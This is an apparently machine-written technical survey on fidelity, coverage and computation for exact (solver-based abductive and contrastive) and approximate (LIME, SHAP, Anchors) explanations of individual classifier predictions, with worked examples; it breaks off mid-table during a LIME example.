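# Exact and approximate explanations of single model predictions: faithfulness to the model and the range of cases covered

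## Explaining one prediction, and what fidelity and coverage measure

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, based on a description of the case. A hospital's classifier, for example, might sort patients into "high risk" and "low risk". The description consists of features, such as age or blood type, and each feature has a domain, which is the set or range of values it can take. Many classifiers learn from data, and some of the most accurate ones, such as neural networks or hundreds of decision trees combined by voting, are too complicated to understand by reading them.

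Explainable AI tries to make machine-learning models understandable. Much of the field's work uses one of two families of methods to explain why a model gave a particular prediction for a particular input. Exact methods use logic to prove that certain feature values of the input guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Approximate methods, of which LIME, SHAP and Anchors are the best known, run the model on a sample of inputs and summarise the results. A correct proof is always true of the model, but it can be slow to find and may apply to hardly any other inputs. Approximate methods can be used on almost any model that one can run, but their explanations may be wrong about the model, and users often can't tell how wrong.

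Comparing exact and approximate explanations requires measuring at least how closely an explanation agrees with the model, usually called fidelity, and how many inputs it applies to, called coverage. Researchers have defined each in several ways.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its definitions with a classifier with three features: blood type (A, B, AB or O), age (from 20 to 80) and weight (from 50 to 150). The classifier predicts a high risk of a disease if age is at least 60 and weight is at least 80, and a low risk otherwise. Blood type does not affect the prediction. The prediction to explain is high risk, for a patient with blood type A, age 65 and weight 85.

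Let f be the classifier, x any input and v the input to explain, where f(v) is "high risk". The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values that the classifier could receive, whether or not a patient like that exists.

One sentence explains this whole classifier, and therefore each of its predictions. Real models can rarely be explained this way. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use decision trees to show the difference between explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction. A person can understand a small tree as a whole, which gives a global explanation. A large tree is too big for that, but each prediction depends only on the path from the root to one leaf, which a person can still read. That path is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one prediction and perhaps for the predictions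 on some similar inputs. A forest of trees or a neural network has no such path, so a separate method has to construct the local explanation afterward.

### Rules and feature weights

Local explanations mostly take one of two forms. A sufficient rule lists conditions that are enough for the prediction, such as "if age is at least 60 and weight is at least 80, the prediction is high risk". Feature weights express each feature's contribution as a number, for instance +0.4 for age, +0.3 for weight and 0 for blood type. Exact methods and Anchors produce rules, while LIME and SHAP produce weights.

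The two forms differ in how easily a reader can tell where they apply. Anyone can check whether a new patient is over 60 and weighs over 80. Dasgupta and colleagues call such explanations explicitly scoped, and note that the scope of feature weights is often left open. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. LIME assigns the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence that contains "not bad". The weight is right for that sentence, but the explanation doesn't show where else it applies, so a reader might be misled by applying it to a sentence that contains "not good".

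*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a definition that fits both forms. It defines a local explanation as a pair consisting of a region R of the input space that contains v and a simple model g, called a local surrogate, that imitates f inside R. For a rule, R is the set of inputs that satisfy the conditions, and g gives the same answer everywhere in R. For LIME, g is roughly a linear model, and R is a neighbourhood of the input that the method leaves implicit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that SHAP does not fit the definition, because its weights come with neither a clear region nor a clear local classifier. Comparing SHAP with a rule therefore requires an added assumption about the region or the classifier.

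### Precision and coverage

Suppose that inputs come from some probability distribution μ, and let A be a rule that v satisfies. Precision is the share of the inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as v. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule:

precision(A) = Pr[ f(x) = f(v) given that x satisfies A ]

coverage(A) = Pr[ x satisfies A ]

with x drawn from μ in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the two measures in this form for Anchors, taking μ to be a distribution of altered copies of the input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's terms translate directly: what they call local mass is coverage, and what they call local loss is, for a rule, one minus precision.

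The patient in the running example satisfies three rules. If all ages between 20 and 80 are equally likely, all weights between 50 and 150 are equally likely, and age and weight are independent, then one third of inputs have an age of at least 60 and seven tenths have a weight of at least 80.

- "Age at least 60" covers 0.33 of the inputs. Of those, only the ones with a weight of at least 80 get the prediction high risk, so the precision is 0.70.
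- "Weight at least 80" covers 0.70 of the inputs, and only a third of those are old enough, so the precision is 0.33.
- "Age at least 60 and weight at least 80" has precision 1 and covers 0.33 × 0.70 = 0.23 of the inputs.

There is a trade-off between how many cases a rule covers and how often it is right. The rule that applies to the most patients is wrong about most of them, while the one that is never wrong covers less than a quarter of the input space.

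Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its coverage, since every input that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. It usually raises precision, but not always. If the third rule also required blood type A, its coverage would drop to 0.06 (assuming the four blood types are equally likely), while its precision would stay at 1.

Neither precision nor coverage means much alone at the extremes. A rule with no conditions covers every input, but its precision is only the share of high-risk predictions, 0.23. A rule that fits only the explained input has perfect precision but adds no information beyond the prediction itself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make the same point about regions in general, so they treat a region's size as something to report rather than maximise.

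On real models, a small gain in precision can come with a large loss of coverage. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports both measures for Anchors and for sufficient explanations from a solver, a program that finds a way to satisfy a set of constraints or shows that none exists. For a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) on a Taiwanese credit dataset, the Anchors rules averaged a precision of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.61, while the solver's explanations averaged 1.00 and 0.04. But for a single decision tree on the same dataset, both methods had a precision of 1.00, and the solver's explanations had the higher coverage, 0.61 against 0.52. So exact explanations are not always narrow. How much coverage they lose depends on the model, and the loss was presumably large for the forest because a proof has to hold for every way in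 which many trees can vote.

### Fidelity

Precision suits explanations that give one answer throughout a region. A surrogate that gives different answers for different inputs needs a more general measure, and fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the model f agree:

fidelity(g) = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from μ

When both output probabilities, it is more informative to average the squared gap between them. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses this version, in which a lower number means better agreement:

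D(g, f) = E[ (g(x) − f(x))² ], with x drawn from μ

Within the region a rule covers, fidelity equals the rule's precision. Over a wider set of inputs, the two can differ. Suppose a reader uses "age at least 60" as a complete surrogate, predicting high risk when it holds and low risk when it doesn't. The surrogate is wrong only about people aged 60 or over who weigh less than 80, who make up a tenth of the input space, so its fidelity is 0.90 although the rule's precision is 0.70. Used the same way, "weight at least 80" has a fidelity of 0.53.

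A surrogate can have high fidelity just because one class is common. One that predicts low risk for everyone has a fidelity of 0.77, but it is wrong about the patient whose prediction it was supposed to explain. Burger corrects for this by dividing the surrogate's error by that of a stated reference and subtracting the result from one. With "low risk for everyone" as the reference, the age surrogate scores 0.57. The weight surrogate scores −1 because it makes twice as many errors as the reference.

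A rule can have low fidelity over a whole dataset and still be right about every input it covers. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, tested rule-finding methods on 35 datasets and measured fidelity as accuracy over a sample of inputs. The rules from their own method had a mean precision of 1.0, meaning they were never wrong about the sampled inputs they covered, but a mean accuracy of only 0.46. Accuracy was low because the rules left many inputs of the explained class uncovered, and each of those counts as an error.

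Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the model is right about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.92, but matched the actual costs with only 0.67. The network itself reached 0.87 on the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to those costs reached 0.78, so it would have been a better guide to them than the surrogate.

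### Which inputs the figures count

Every formula above contains μ, so changing μ changes the result even when the model and the explanation stay the same. The table gives precision and then coverage for the three rules under three choices of μ. The clinic sees only patients aged 60 to 80, and the neighbourhood contains ages and weights within 10 of the explained patient's. All values within these ranges are equally likely.

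| Rule | Whole input space | Clinic for over-60s | Neighbourhood of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at least 60 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Weight at least 80 | 0.33 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Both | 1.00 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.56 |

The rule "weight at least 80" is poor over the whole input space, perfect in the clinic, and exactly as good as the age rule in the neighbourhood. Only the combined rule keeps its precision in all three, because a rule with no exceptions anywhere in the input space has none in any part of it. This is the main attraction of exact explanations, but it applies only to precision. Their coverage still varies with the set of cases, as it does for other explanations.

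Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may need reassessing in each new setting. In their example, an explanation of an animal recogniser that leaves out special cases such as marsupials might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

A surrogate's fidelity also depends on which inputs it is measured on. Burger explained a small neural network at 50 points and measured the squared gap between surrogate and network. The gap averaged 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods and about twice that, 0.1094, close to the explained points. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. Burger had picked points on the boundary between the two classes, where the gap is probably largest. Eshbaugh found a similar difference with California house prices, where a linear surrogate matched a neural network with an R² of about 0.65 on the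 middle 80% of the income range and 0.289 on the lowest tenth.

Papers also differ in what they count as coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues measure the share of altered copies of the input that an explanation covers, and *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* uses the share of records in a validation dataset. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, instead use the radius of a sphere around the input. Izza and colleagues take the fraction of each feature's range that the explanation allows and multiply the fractions together. A second version uses the fraction of training records that the explanation allows for each feature. That product equals the true share of records only if the features are independent. If half of all patients are over 60 and the same half weigh over 80 kg, the product is 0.25 but the real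 share is 0.5.

Even when the inputs are settled, two measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common tests for explanations that pick out a set of words. Sufficiency keeps only the chosen words and checks that the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness deletes the chosen words and checks that the prediction changes. For example, a spam filter might flag any message that contains both "free" and "prize", or both "wire" and "transfer". If a message contains all four words, the explanation "free, prize" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because "wire" and "transfer" remain after the deletion. The explanation "free, wire" does the opposite. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible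 for each pair of the three measures they examine, and argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which measure to use.

There is no agreed protocol for measuring fidelity or coverage. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They list fidelity and coverage among seven separate qualities that an explanation might have. A coverage of 0.3 in one paper and 0.1 in another may well describe the same explanation. Comparisons within a single paper, on the same models and inputs, are much safer.

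### Reach

A method's reach is the range of models and inputs for which it returns an answer within the available time and memory. Unlike coverage, reach is a property of the method rather than of an explanation. Every method would finish immediately on the running example, so differences in reach appear only with larger models.

Izza and colleagues searched for explanations with the largest possible coverage, allowing 15 minutes for each input. They tried 25 inputs for a random forest on a wine dataset. A solver for weighted logical constraints ran out of time on 22 of them, and on 20 after the researchers rewrote the problem more compactly. A commercial integer programming solver, working on essentially the same formulation, finished all 25. Switching solvers increased the number of inputs that got an explanation, but it could not have improved coverage, because all the solvers searched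 for an explanation of the same maximum size.

Approximate methods can also run out of time or memory. In the tree-ensemble experiments, Anchors could not complete one census dataset on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues tried to explain 350 predictions but compared the methods on only 322, because Anchors and a second method ran out of time or memory on the rest. The missing inputs were probably the hard ones. If so, the averages for precision and coverage describe only the easier part of the test, and a method that often fails can look better than it is.

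## How an exact minimal explanation is computed

An exact explanation of the patient's high-risk prediction is a set of the patient's own feature values that guarantees it. Let S be a set of features, and let xᵢ and vᵢ be the values of feature i in x and in v. S is a sufficient set if it meets this condition:

for every x in the input space, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The features outside S can take any values, in any combination. For the patient with blood type A, age 65 and weight 85, {age, weight} is a sufficient set, because the model predicts high risk for everyone of that age and weight, whatever their blood type. {age} alone is not sufficient, because the model predicts low risk for a 65-year-old who weighs 60. The set of all three features is trivially sufficient.

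An exact minimal explanation is a sufficient set that loses its guarantee if one removes any feature. Here that set is {age, weight}. To confirm that a set is minimal, one only needs to try removing each feature on its own. Removing more features only adds inputs that the guarantee must cover, so if the guarantee fails without age, it also fails without age and weight.

The condition fixes exact values rather than ranges. Written as a rule, the explanation is "age is 65 and weight is 85". If ages and weights are whole numbers, this rule covers one of the 6,161 possible pairs, far fewer than the rule "age at least 60 and weight at least 80" covers.

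### From compiled models to solver calls

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced these explanations in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* and called them prime-implicant explanations. In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal combination of conditions that makes a formula true. They worked mainly with naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. Their method translates the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph whose paths lead from feature to feature and end in yes or no. The diagram makes exactly the same decisions as the classifier, and explanations are comparatively easy to compute from it.

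The translation into a diagram takes the most computation. Shih and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) later tested a compiler of this kind on 37 naive Bayes classifiers in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. It translated 9 of them within the limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory per classifier.

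Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the translation. They wrote the model as a set of constraints and asked a solver only about the prediction at hand. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to facts that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction and the facts are feature values, so the result is called an abductive explanation, or AXp. Some later papers call it a sufficient reason. They first demonstrated the approach on neural networks. It works for any model that can be expressed in the solver's language, but it requires access to the model's internals.

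### Deleting features one at a time

The basic algorithm starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn. For each feature, it uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies the model's constraints, keeps the values of the other features still in the set, and has a different class from the original prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature is unnecessary and the algorithm drops it. If the solver finds such a counterexample, the algorithm keeps the feature.

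On the running example this takes three calls:

| Feature tried | Values kept | Low-risk input found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | age 65, weight 85 | none | drop |
| Age | weight 85 | blood type A, age 40, weight 85 | keep |
| Weight | age 65 | blood type A, age 65, weight 60 | keep |

One pass over the features is enough. If the algorithm had to keep a feature when more of the others were fixed, it still has to keep that feature at the end, when fewer are fixed.

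The solver's work is easier to see in a model that uses arithmetic. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) extended the method to boosted trees, in which many small decision trees each add a number to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Their example model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree. It classifies a bear as a mammal. The data describe each animal with 17 features, but the trees use only seven, so the other ten can be dropped from the explanation immediately.

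| Question | Class it scores | Score if yes | Score if no | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers? | bird | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | no |
| Milk? | mammal | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | yes |
| Backbone? | invertebrate | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | yes |
| Venomous? | reptile | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | no |
| Fins? | fish | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | no |
| Six legs? | bug | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | no |
| Tail? | amphibian | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | no |

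Each row becomes a pair of constraints, such as "if milk is true, the mammal score is 0.3615" and "if milk is false, the mammal score is −0.0537". Another constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as mammal.

The algorithm tries feathers first. With milk fixed, the mammal score stays at 0.3615 and the bird score reaches only 0.2853, even for a feathered animal. The solver finds no counterexample, so the algorithm drops feathers. It tries milk next. With both feathers and milk free, the solver finds an animal with feathers and no milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so milk stays. In the five remaining checks, no other class can score above 0.1946, so the algorithm drops all five features and the explanation is {milk}. This model classifies any animal that gives milk as a mammal, whatever its other features.

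That explanation covers half of all combinations of the seven answers. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile with a much lower score, 0.0290. The explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for this prediction needs six of the seven features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It covers 1 in 64 combinations. Coverage can therefore differ greatly between two predictions of the same model, depending on how far ahead the winning class is.

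### Writing larger trees as constraints

Real trees test numbers against thresholds, and a class usually has many trees. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the translation with a boosted-tree model that identifies three species of iris from flower measurements. Across all the trees, the tests on petal length use four thresholds: 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85. These divide the possible lengths into five intervals, and any two lengths in the same interval give the same result on every test. A few true-or-false variables can therefore record everything about petal length that affects the prediction. Each leaf also has a variable, which is true exactly when every test on the path to that leaf has the outcome that leads there.

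The last step is to compare the totals. The 2019 version used an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic and logic together. The 2022 version uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the mandatory constraints and maximises the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. For each rival class, the solver maximises the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative for every rival, no counterexample exists and the set is sufficient.

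For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the model predicts the species setosa with a score of 0.723. If only the petal length is fixed, versicolor can score at most 0.641 and virginica stays at −0.416, so {petal length} is a sufficient set. The proof holds for every petal length below 2.45, because the constraints record only the interval. The explanation as defined is "petal length is 1.4", which covers fewer cases than the solver has proved. Interval explanations include such ranges and can often widen them.

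Switching from an SMT solver to a MaxSAT solver made explanations much faster to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two versions on 21 datasets with up to 60 features, using models with 50 trees per class. The MaxSAT version took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at worst, while the SMT version took 16.7 seconds on average and 1,482 at worst. Both versions return the same explanation for a given input, so the only gain is that more cases can be explained in a practical amount of time.

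### Why the order of deletion matters

The pit viper has more than one minimal explanation. If the algorithm tries "venomous" first, it can drop that feature, because the reptile score falls only to −0.0445, which is still higher than the scores of the other six classes. It must then keep "tail", since an animal without one would score 0.0079 as an amphibian. If the algorithm tries "tail" first, it can drop "tail", because the reptile score is still 0.0290 and no amphibian score can match it. It must then keep "venomous". Both explanations are proved and minimal, but a user who sees only one might wrongly conclude that the missing feature doesn't affect the prediction.

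Different orders can also give explanations of different lengths. Shih and colleagues use a naive Bayes classifier that decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, applying for the first time, passing the entrance exam, and a good grade average. It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.50. A "yes" always raises the probability, so to check a set one only has to look at the applicant who has those features and no others. For an applicant with all four, their published probabilities lead to three minimal explanations:

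- Work experience and a good grade average. The worst-case probability is 0.91.
- First application, entrance exam and a good grade average, with a worst case of 0.61.
- Work experience, first application and entrance exam, with a worst case of 0.56.

An algorithm that begins by removing work experience ends up with three features, while one that begins by removing first application and then the exam ends up with two. The two-feature explanation covers a quarter of the 16 possible applicants and each three-feature explanation covers an eighth, so an arbitrary choice of removal order can halve the coverage.

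The number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier approves any applicant who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of these criteria guarantee approval, but no 9 are enough, so each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 is a minimal explanation. With 40 criteria and a threshold of 20, there are about 138 billion.

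A single prediction by a trained model can also have a large number of minimal explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed the minimal explanations of 94,174 naive Bayes predictions, stopping at a million for each. Some predictions had only one explanation and others reached the limit, and the average was about 29,200. Listing a million never took more than 12 seconds, but a list that long is impractical for a person to read. The researchers suggest counting how often each feature appears in the list, which gives a rough ranking of the features by importance.

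### Contrastive sets

A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, with the others held fixed, to make the model predict another class. The high-risk patient has two such sets, {age} and {weight}. Lowering either the age to 50 or the weight to 70 is enough to change the prediction, while changing the blood type never helps.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that a prediction's minimal sufficient sets (its exact minimal explanations) and its contrastive sets determine each other. The exact minimal explanations are the minimal sets that share at least one element with every contrastive set, and vice versa. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

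A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If S is not sufficient, some input agrees with v on S but gets a different class. The features on which that input differs from v form a contrastive set that S does not hit. Conversely, if S does not hit some contrastive set, one can change the class by changing only features in that set. This leaves S unchanged, so S is not sufficient.

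For the high-risk patient, a set that hits both {age} and {weight} must contain both features, which gives the explanation {age, weight} again. An example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also has one sufficient set of two features and two contrastive sets of one feature each. For a low-risk patient aged 40 who weighs 60, either value alone guarantees low risk, so {age} and {weight} are both exact minimal explanations. Changing the prediction requires raising both values, so the only contrastive set is {age, weight}.

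*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, as a consequence of this duality, a feature belongs to some exact minimal explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. This makes it possible to rule out a feature without listing every explanation, which helps when there are too many. Blood type, for example, is in no contrastive set, so it can't appear in any minimal explanation of the patient's prediction. The duality also holds for interval explanations, according to *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023).

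### Finding a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm can stop at a three-feature explanation when a two-feature one exists. To find a smallest explanation, the algorithm in the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues instead starts with feature sets that are too small and uses counterexamples to enlarge them. It keeps a collection of feature sets, each of which must share at least one feature with any sufficient set. At each step, it computes a smallest set that shares a feature with every set in the collection, then uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the features that changed in the solver's counterexample are added to the collection as a new set.

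A possible run for the applicant with all four features goes like this:

1. The collection is empty, so the first guess is the empty set. The solver finds a rejected applicant who lacks work experience and has applied before. Every sufficient set must therefore contain work experience or first application.
2. The next guess is {work experience}. The solver finds a rejected applicant who has work experience but has applied before and has poor grades, which adds {first application, grade average} to the collection.
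3. {First application} hits both sets. The solver finds a rejected first-time applicant without work experience or a pass in the exam, which adds {work experience, entrance exam}.
4. No single feature hits all three sets. {Work experience, grade average} does, and the solver finds no rejected applicant who has both. The algorithm stops.

The answer must be a smallest explanation because every sufficient set shares at least one feature with each set in the collection, and no single feature is in all of them. The run needed only three of the prediction's five contrastive sets, but in the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially.

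### What it costs

For tree ensembles and neural networks, checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. Running the model on a single counterexample is enough to show that a set is not sufficient. Proving that a set is sufficient requires ruling out every counterexample, and no known method does this quickly for all such models. Solvers can still often do it, because real models are rarely as hard to check as the worst case.

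Computing a minimal explanation takes one of these checks per feature, so 60 features require 60 checks. Finding a smallest explanation is harder still, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which roughly means searching through candidate sets when checking even one is already hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises how the difficulty depends on the model. Finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for a single decision tree and second-level hard for a neural network. Finding a smallest contrastive set is easier. It takes polynomial time for a decision tree and is NP-hard for a neural network.

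In boosted-tree experiments from 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues compared minimal explanations with the smallest ones, which take longer to compute. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, minimal explanations averaged 9.0 features and took about 8 seconds, while the smallest averaged 6.3 features and took 63 seconds. On census data with 12 features, minimal explanations averaged 4.2 features and took 0.4 seconds, while the smallest averaged 3.9 features and took 1.6 seconds. Most later work on ensembles computes minimal explanations rather than the smallest ones. That seems reasonable when the difference in size is as small as in the census data, but less so when it is as large as in the German credit data, because three extra features can greatly reduce coverage.

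### Models that are easy to explain

Computing a minimal explanation for a single decision tree requires no solver. To check a set of features, one tests whether their fixed values rule out every leaf that predicts a different class. This check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so a minimal explanation can be found in polynomial time.

Computing a minimal explanation for a decision tree is still worthwhile, because the path to the leaf can include unnecessary tests. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues uses a small textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skip" for any long item. For a short item, it predicts "read" if the thread is new. If the short item is a follow-up, it predicts "read" only when the author is known. A short follow-up by a known author passes through all three tests. But a short item by a known author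 gets "read" whether or not the thread is new, so the explanation needs only the length and the author. The path is sufficient but not minimal, and dropping the thread test doubles the explanation's coverage.

Even a smallest explanation can be computed quickly for naive Bayes and linear classifiers. These models add up one contribution per feature and compare the total with zero, so each feature's worst case is independent of the others. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. The total for one listener is 2.56, and a positive total means young. Changing the four answers to their least favourable values would lower the total by 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49 respectively, to −12.26. Fixing a station's answer prevents its drop, so the explanation has to fix enough answers to prevent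 drops of more than 12.26. Fixing the stations with the largest drops first achieves this with the fewest stations. The first two prevent 12.33, which leaves a worst-case total of 0.07, so the prediction is still young.

Taking the largest drops first always gives a smallest explanation, because no other choice of the same number of features prevents a larger total drop. Nearly all the computation is sorting the features. In the experiments, a single explanation took at most some tens of microseconds, while SHAP took an average of 99.6 seconds for the same classifiers. On models this simple, exact methods can therefore be a million times faster than sampling.

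### How far tree and rule ensembles scale

Running time becomes a practical limit for ensembles, and results depend heavily on the solver. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, compared two programs on 20 datasets, using random forests of 100 trees with a depth of up to 6 and a limit of 100 seconds per prediction. PyXAI, which is based on a SAT solver (a solver for purely logical constraints), found a minimal sufficient set every time. Their own program, which uses answer set programming, a style of logic programming suited to listing many solutions, succeeded in 57.7% of cases. They attribute the failures mainly to memory, because their solver first writes out every possible combination of the rules. PyXAI's perfect score warrants some caution, since Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for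 Rule Ensembles*, left it out of their own comparison because of documented defects.

Takemura and colleagues also tested a kind of exact explanation for forests that is easier to compute. They check whether a set of features forces the votes of more than half of the trees individually, rather than whether it forces the vote of the forest as a whole. Any set that passes this check is sufficient to guarantee the prediction. It may contain unnecessary features, because a majority can be guaranteed even when different trees form it for different inputs. Their program found an explanation of this kind in 98.7% of cases, compared with just over half for truly minimal explanations. Because these explanations can be longer, they presumably apply to fewer inputs.

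Hu and colleagues instead replaced boosted trees with rule ensembles. A rule ensemble is a list of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to a class's score when its conditions hold. A boosted-tree model is equivalent to a rule ensemble with one rule for every path, but the number of paths can double with each extra level of depth. Someone training a rule ensemble directly can choose the number of rules in advance. On 21 tabular datasets, the trained tree models had an average of 401 distinct paths and the rule ensembles had an average of 130 rules, with almost the same test accuracy (0.933 and 0.931). A MaxSAT solver took an average of 0.72 seconds per explanation for the trees and 0.09 seconds for the rules. The slowest explanations took 13.6 and 1.2 seconds, respectively.

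Hu and colleagues then replaced MaxSAT with a plain SAT solver, which searches for any input on which a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class, rather than for the highest score the rival could reach. The encoding needs whole-number weights, so they rounded the weights to one or two decimal places and scaled them up. On the tabular data, this reduced the average time to 0.02 seconds with two decimals and 0.01 seconds with one.

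A much harder test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images in which every pixel is a feature. The models had between 10,000 and 20,000 paths or rules, and each explanation had a two-hour time limit.

| Model | Weights | Average time per explanation | Effect of rounding on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | full | 3,773 s | – |
| Rules | full | 3,286 s | – |
| Rules | two decimals | 1,064 s | at most 0.1 points |
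| Trees | one decimal | 144 s | at most 0.1 points |
| Rules | one decimal | 24 s | 2.3 to 4.9 points lower |

Trees with two decimals are missing from the table because fewer than a fifth of those runs finished in time.

On these images, rounding the weights seems to matter more than switching from trees to rules, although Hu and colleagues present the results as a case for rule ensembles. With full weights, switching to rules cut the running time by only 13%. Rounding the trees' weights to one decimal and changing the solver made the trees 26 times faster and barely affected their accuracy. Rounded rules were faster still, but noticeably less accurate. On the tabular data, however, switching to rules gave a speed-up of about eight times on its own.

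Rounding also changes the model that the proof applies to. An explanation computed from rounded weights is exact for the rounded model but isn't guaranteed to hold for the original. Two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree about particular inputs, and one disagreement among the inputs that an explanation covers makes it false for the original model. The simplest remedy is to use the rounded model for the predictions as well.

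## How LIME and SHAP approximate a model around one input

LIME and SHAP only need to run the model, unlike a solver. They vary some of the input's feature values, record how the output changes, and summarise those changes as one weight per feature.

### The steps of LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one input, so LIME approximates it there with a linear model.

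LIME first describes the input with yes/no variables that a person can understand. For a text, each variable records whether a certain word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. The input itself has the value 1 for every variable. The method then takes four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input by switching a random selection of the variables to 0, for example by deleting words.
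2. Run the model f on each copy z and record the output f(z), usually the probability of the class to explain.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input.
4. Fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The weight comes from a formula called a kernel, where D(v, z) is the distance between the input v and the copy:

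π(z) = exp( −D(v, z)² / σ² )

The user sets σ, the kernel width (or bandwidth). With a small σ only the nearest copies matter, and with a very large one all copies count almost equally. LIME then looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all copies and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

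Nearly all the computing time goes to running the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

### A fit on the running example

Let z1 be 1 if age is at least 60, and z2 be 1 if weight is at least 80. The high-risk patient has 1 for both. The model outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copies split evenly among the four combinations. A copy that differs from the patient in one variable is at distance 1 and gets the weight w = exp(−1/σ²). A copy that differs in both is at distance √2 and gets w². Least squares then gives

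g(z) = −p² + p·z1 + p·z2, with p = 1/(1 + w)

Here p is the weighted share of copies in which z1 is 1, and also the weighted share in which z2 is 1. The gap between the model and the surrogate is (z1 − p)(z2 − p). Under the weights, this gap averages zero and is uncorrelated with either variable, so changing the three numbers in g cannot reduce the error.

| Copy | Model | Surrogate, w = 1 | Miss | Surrogate, w = 0.25 | Miss |
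|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions, like the patient | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
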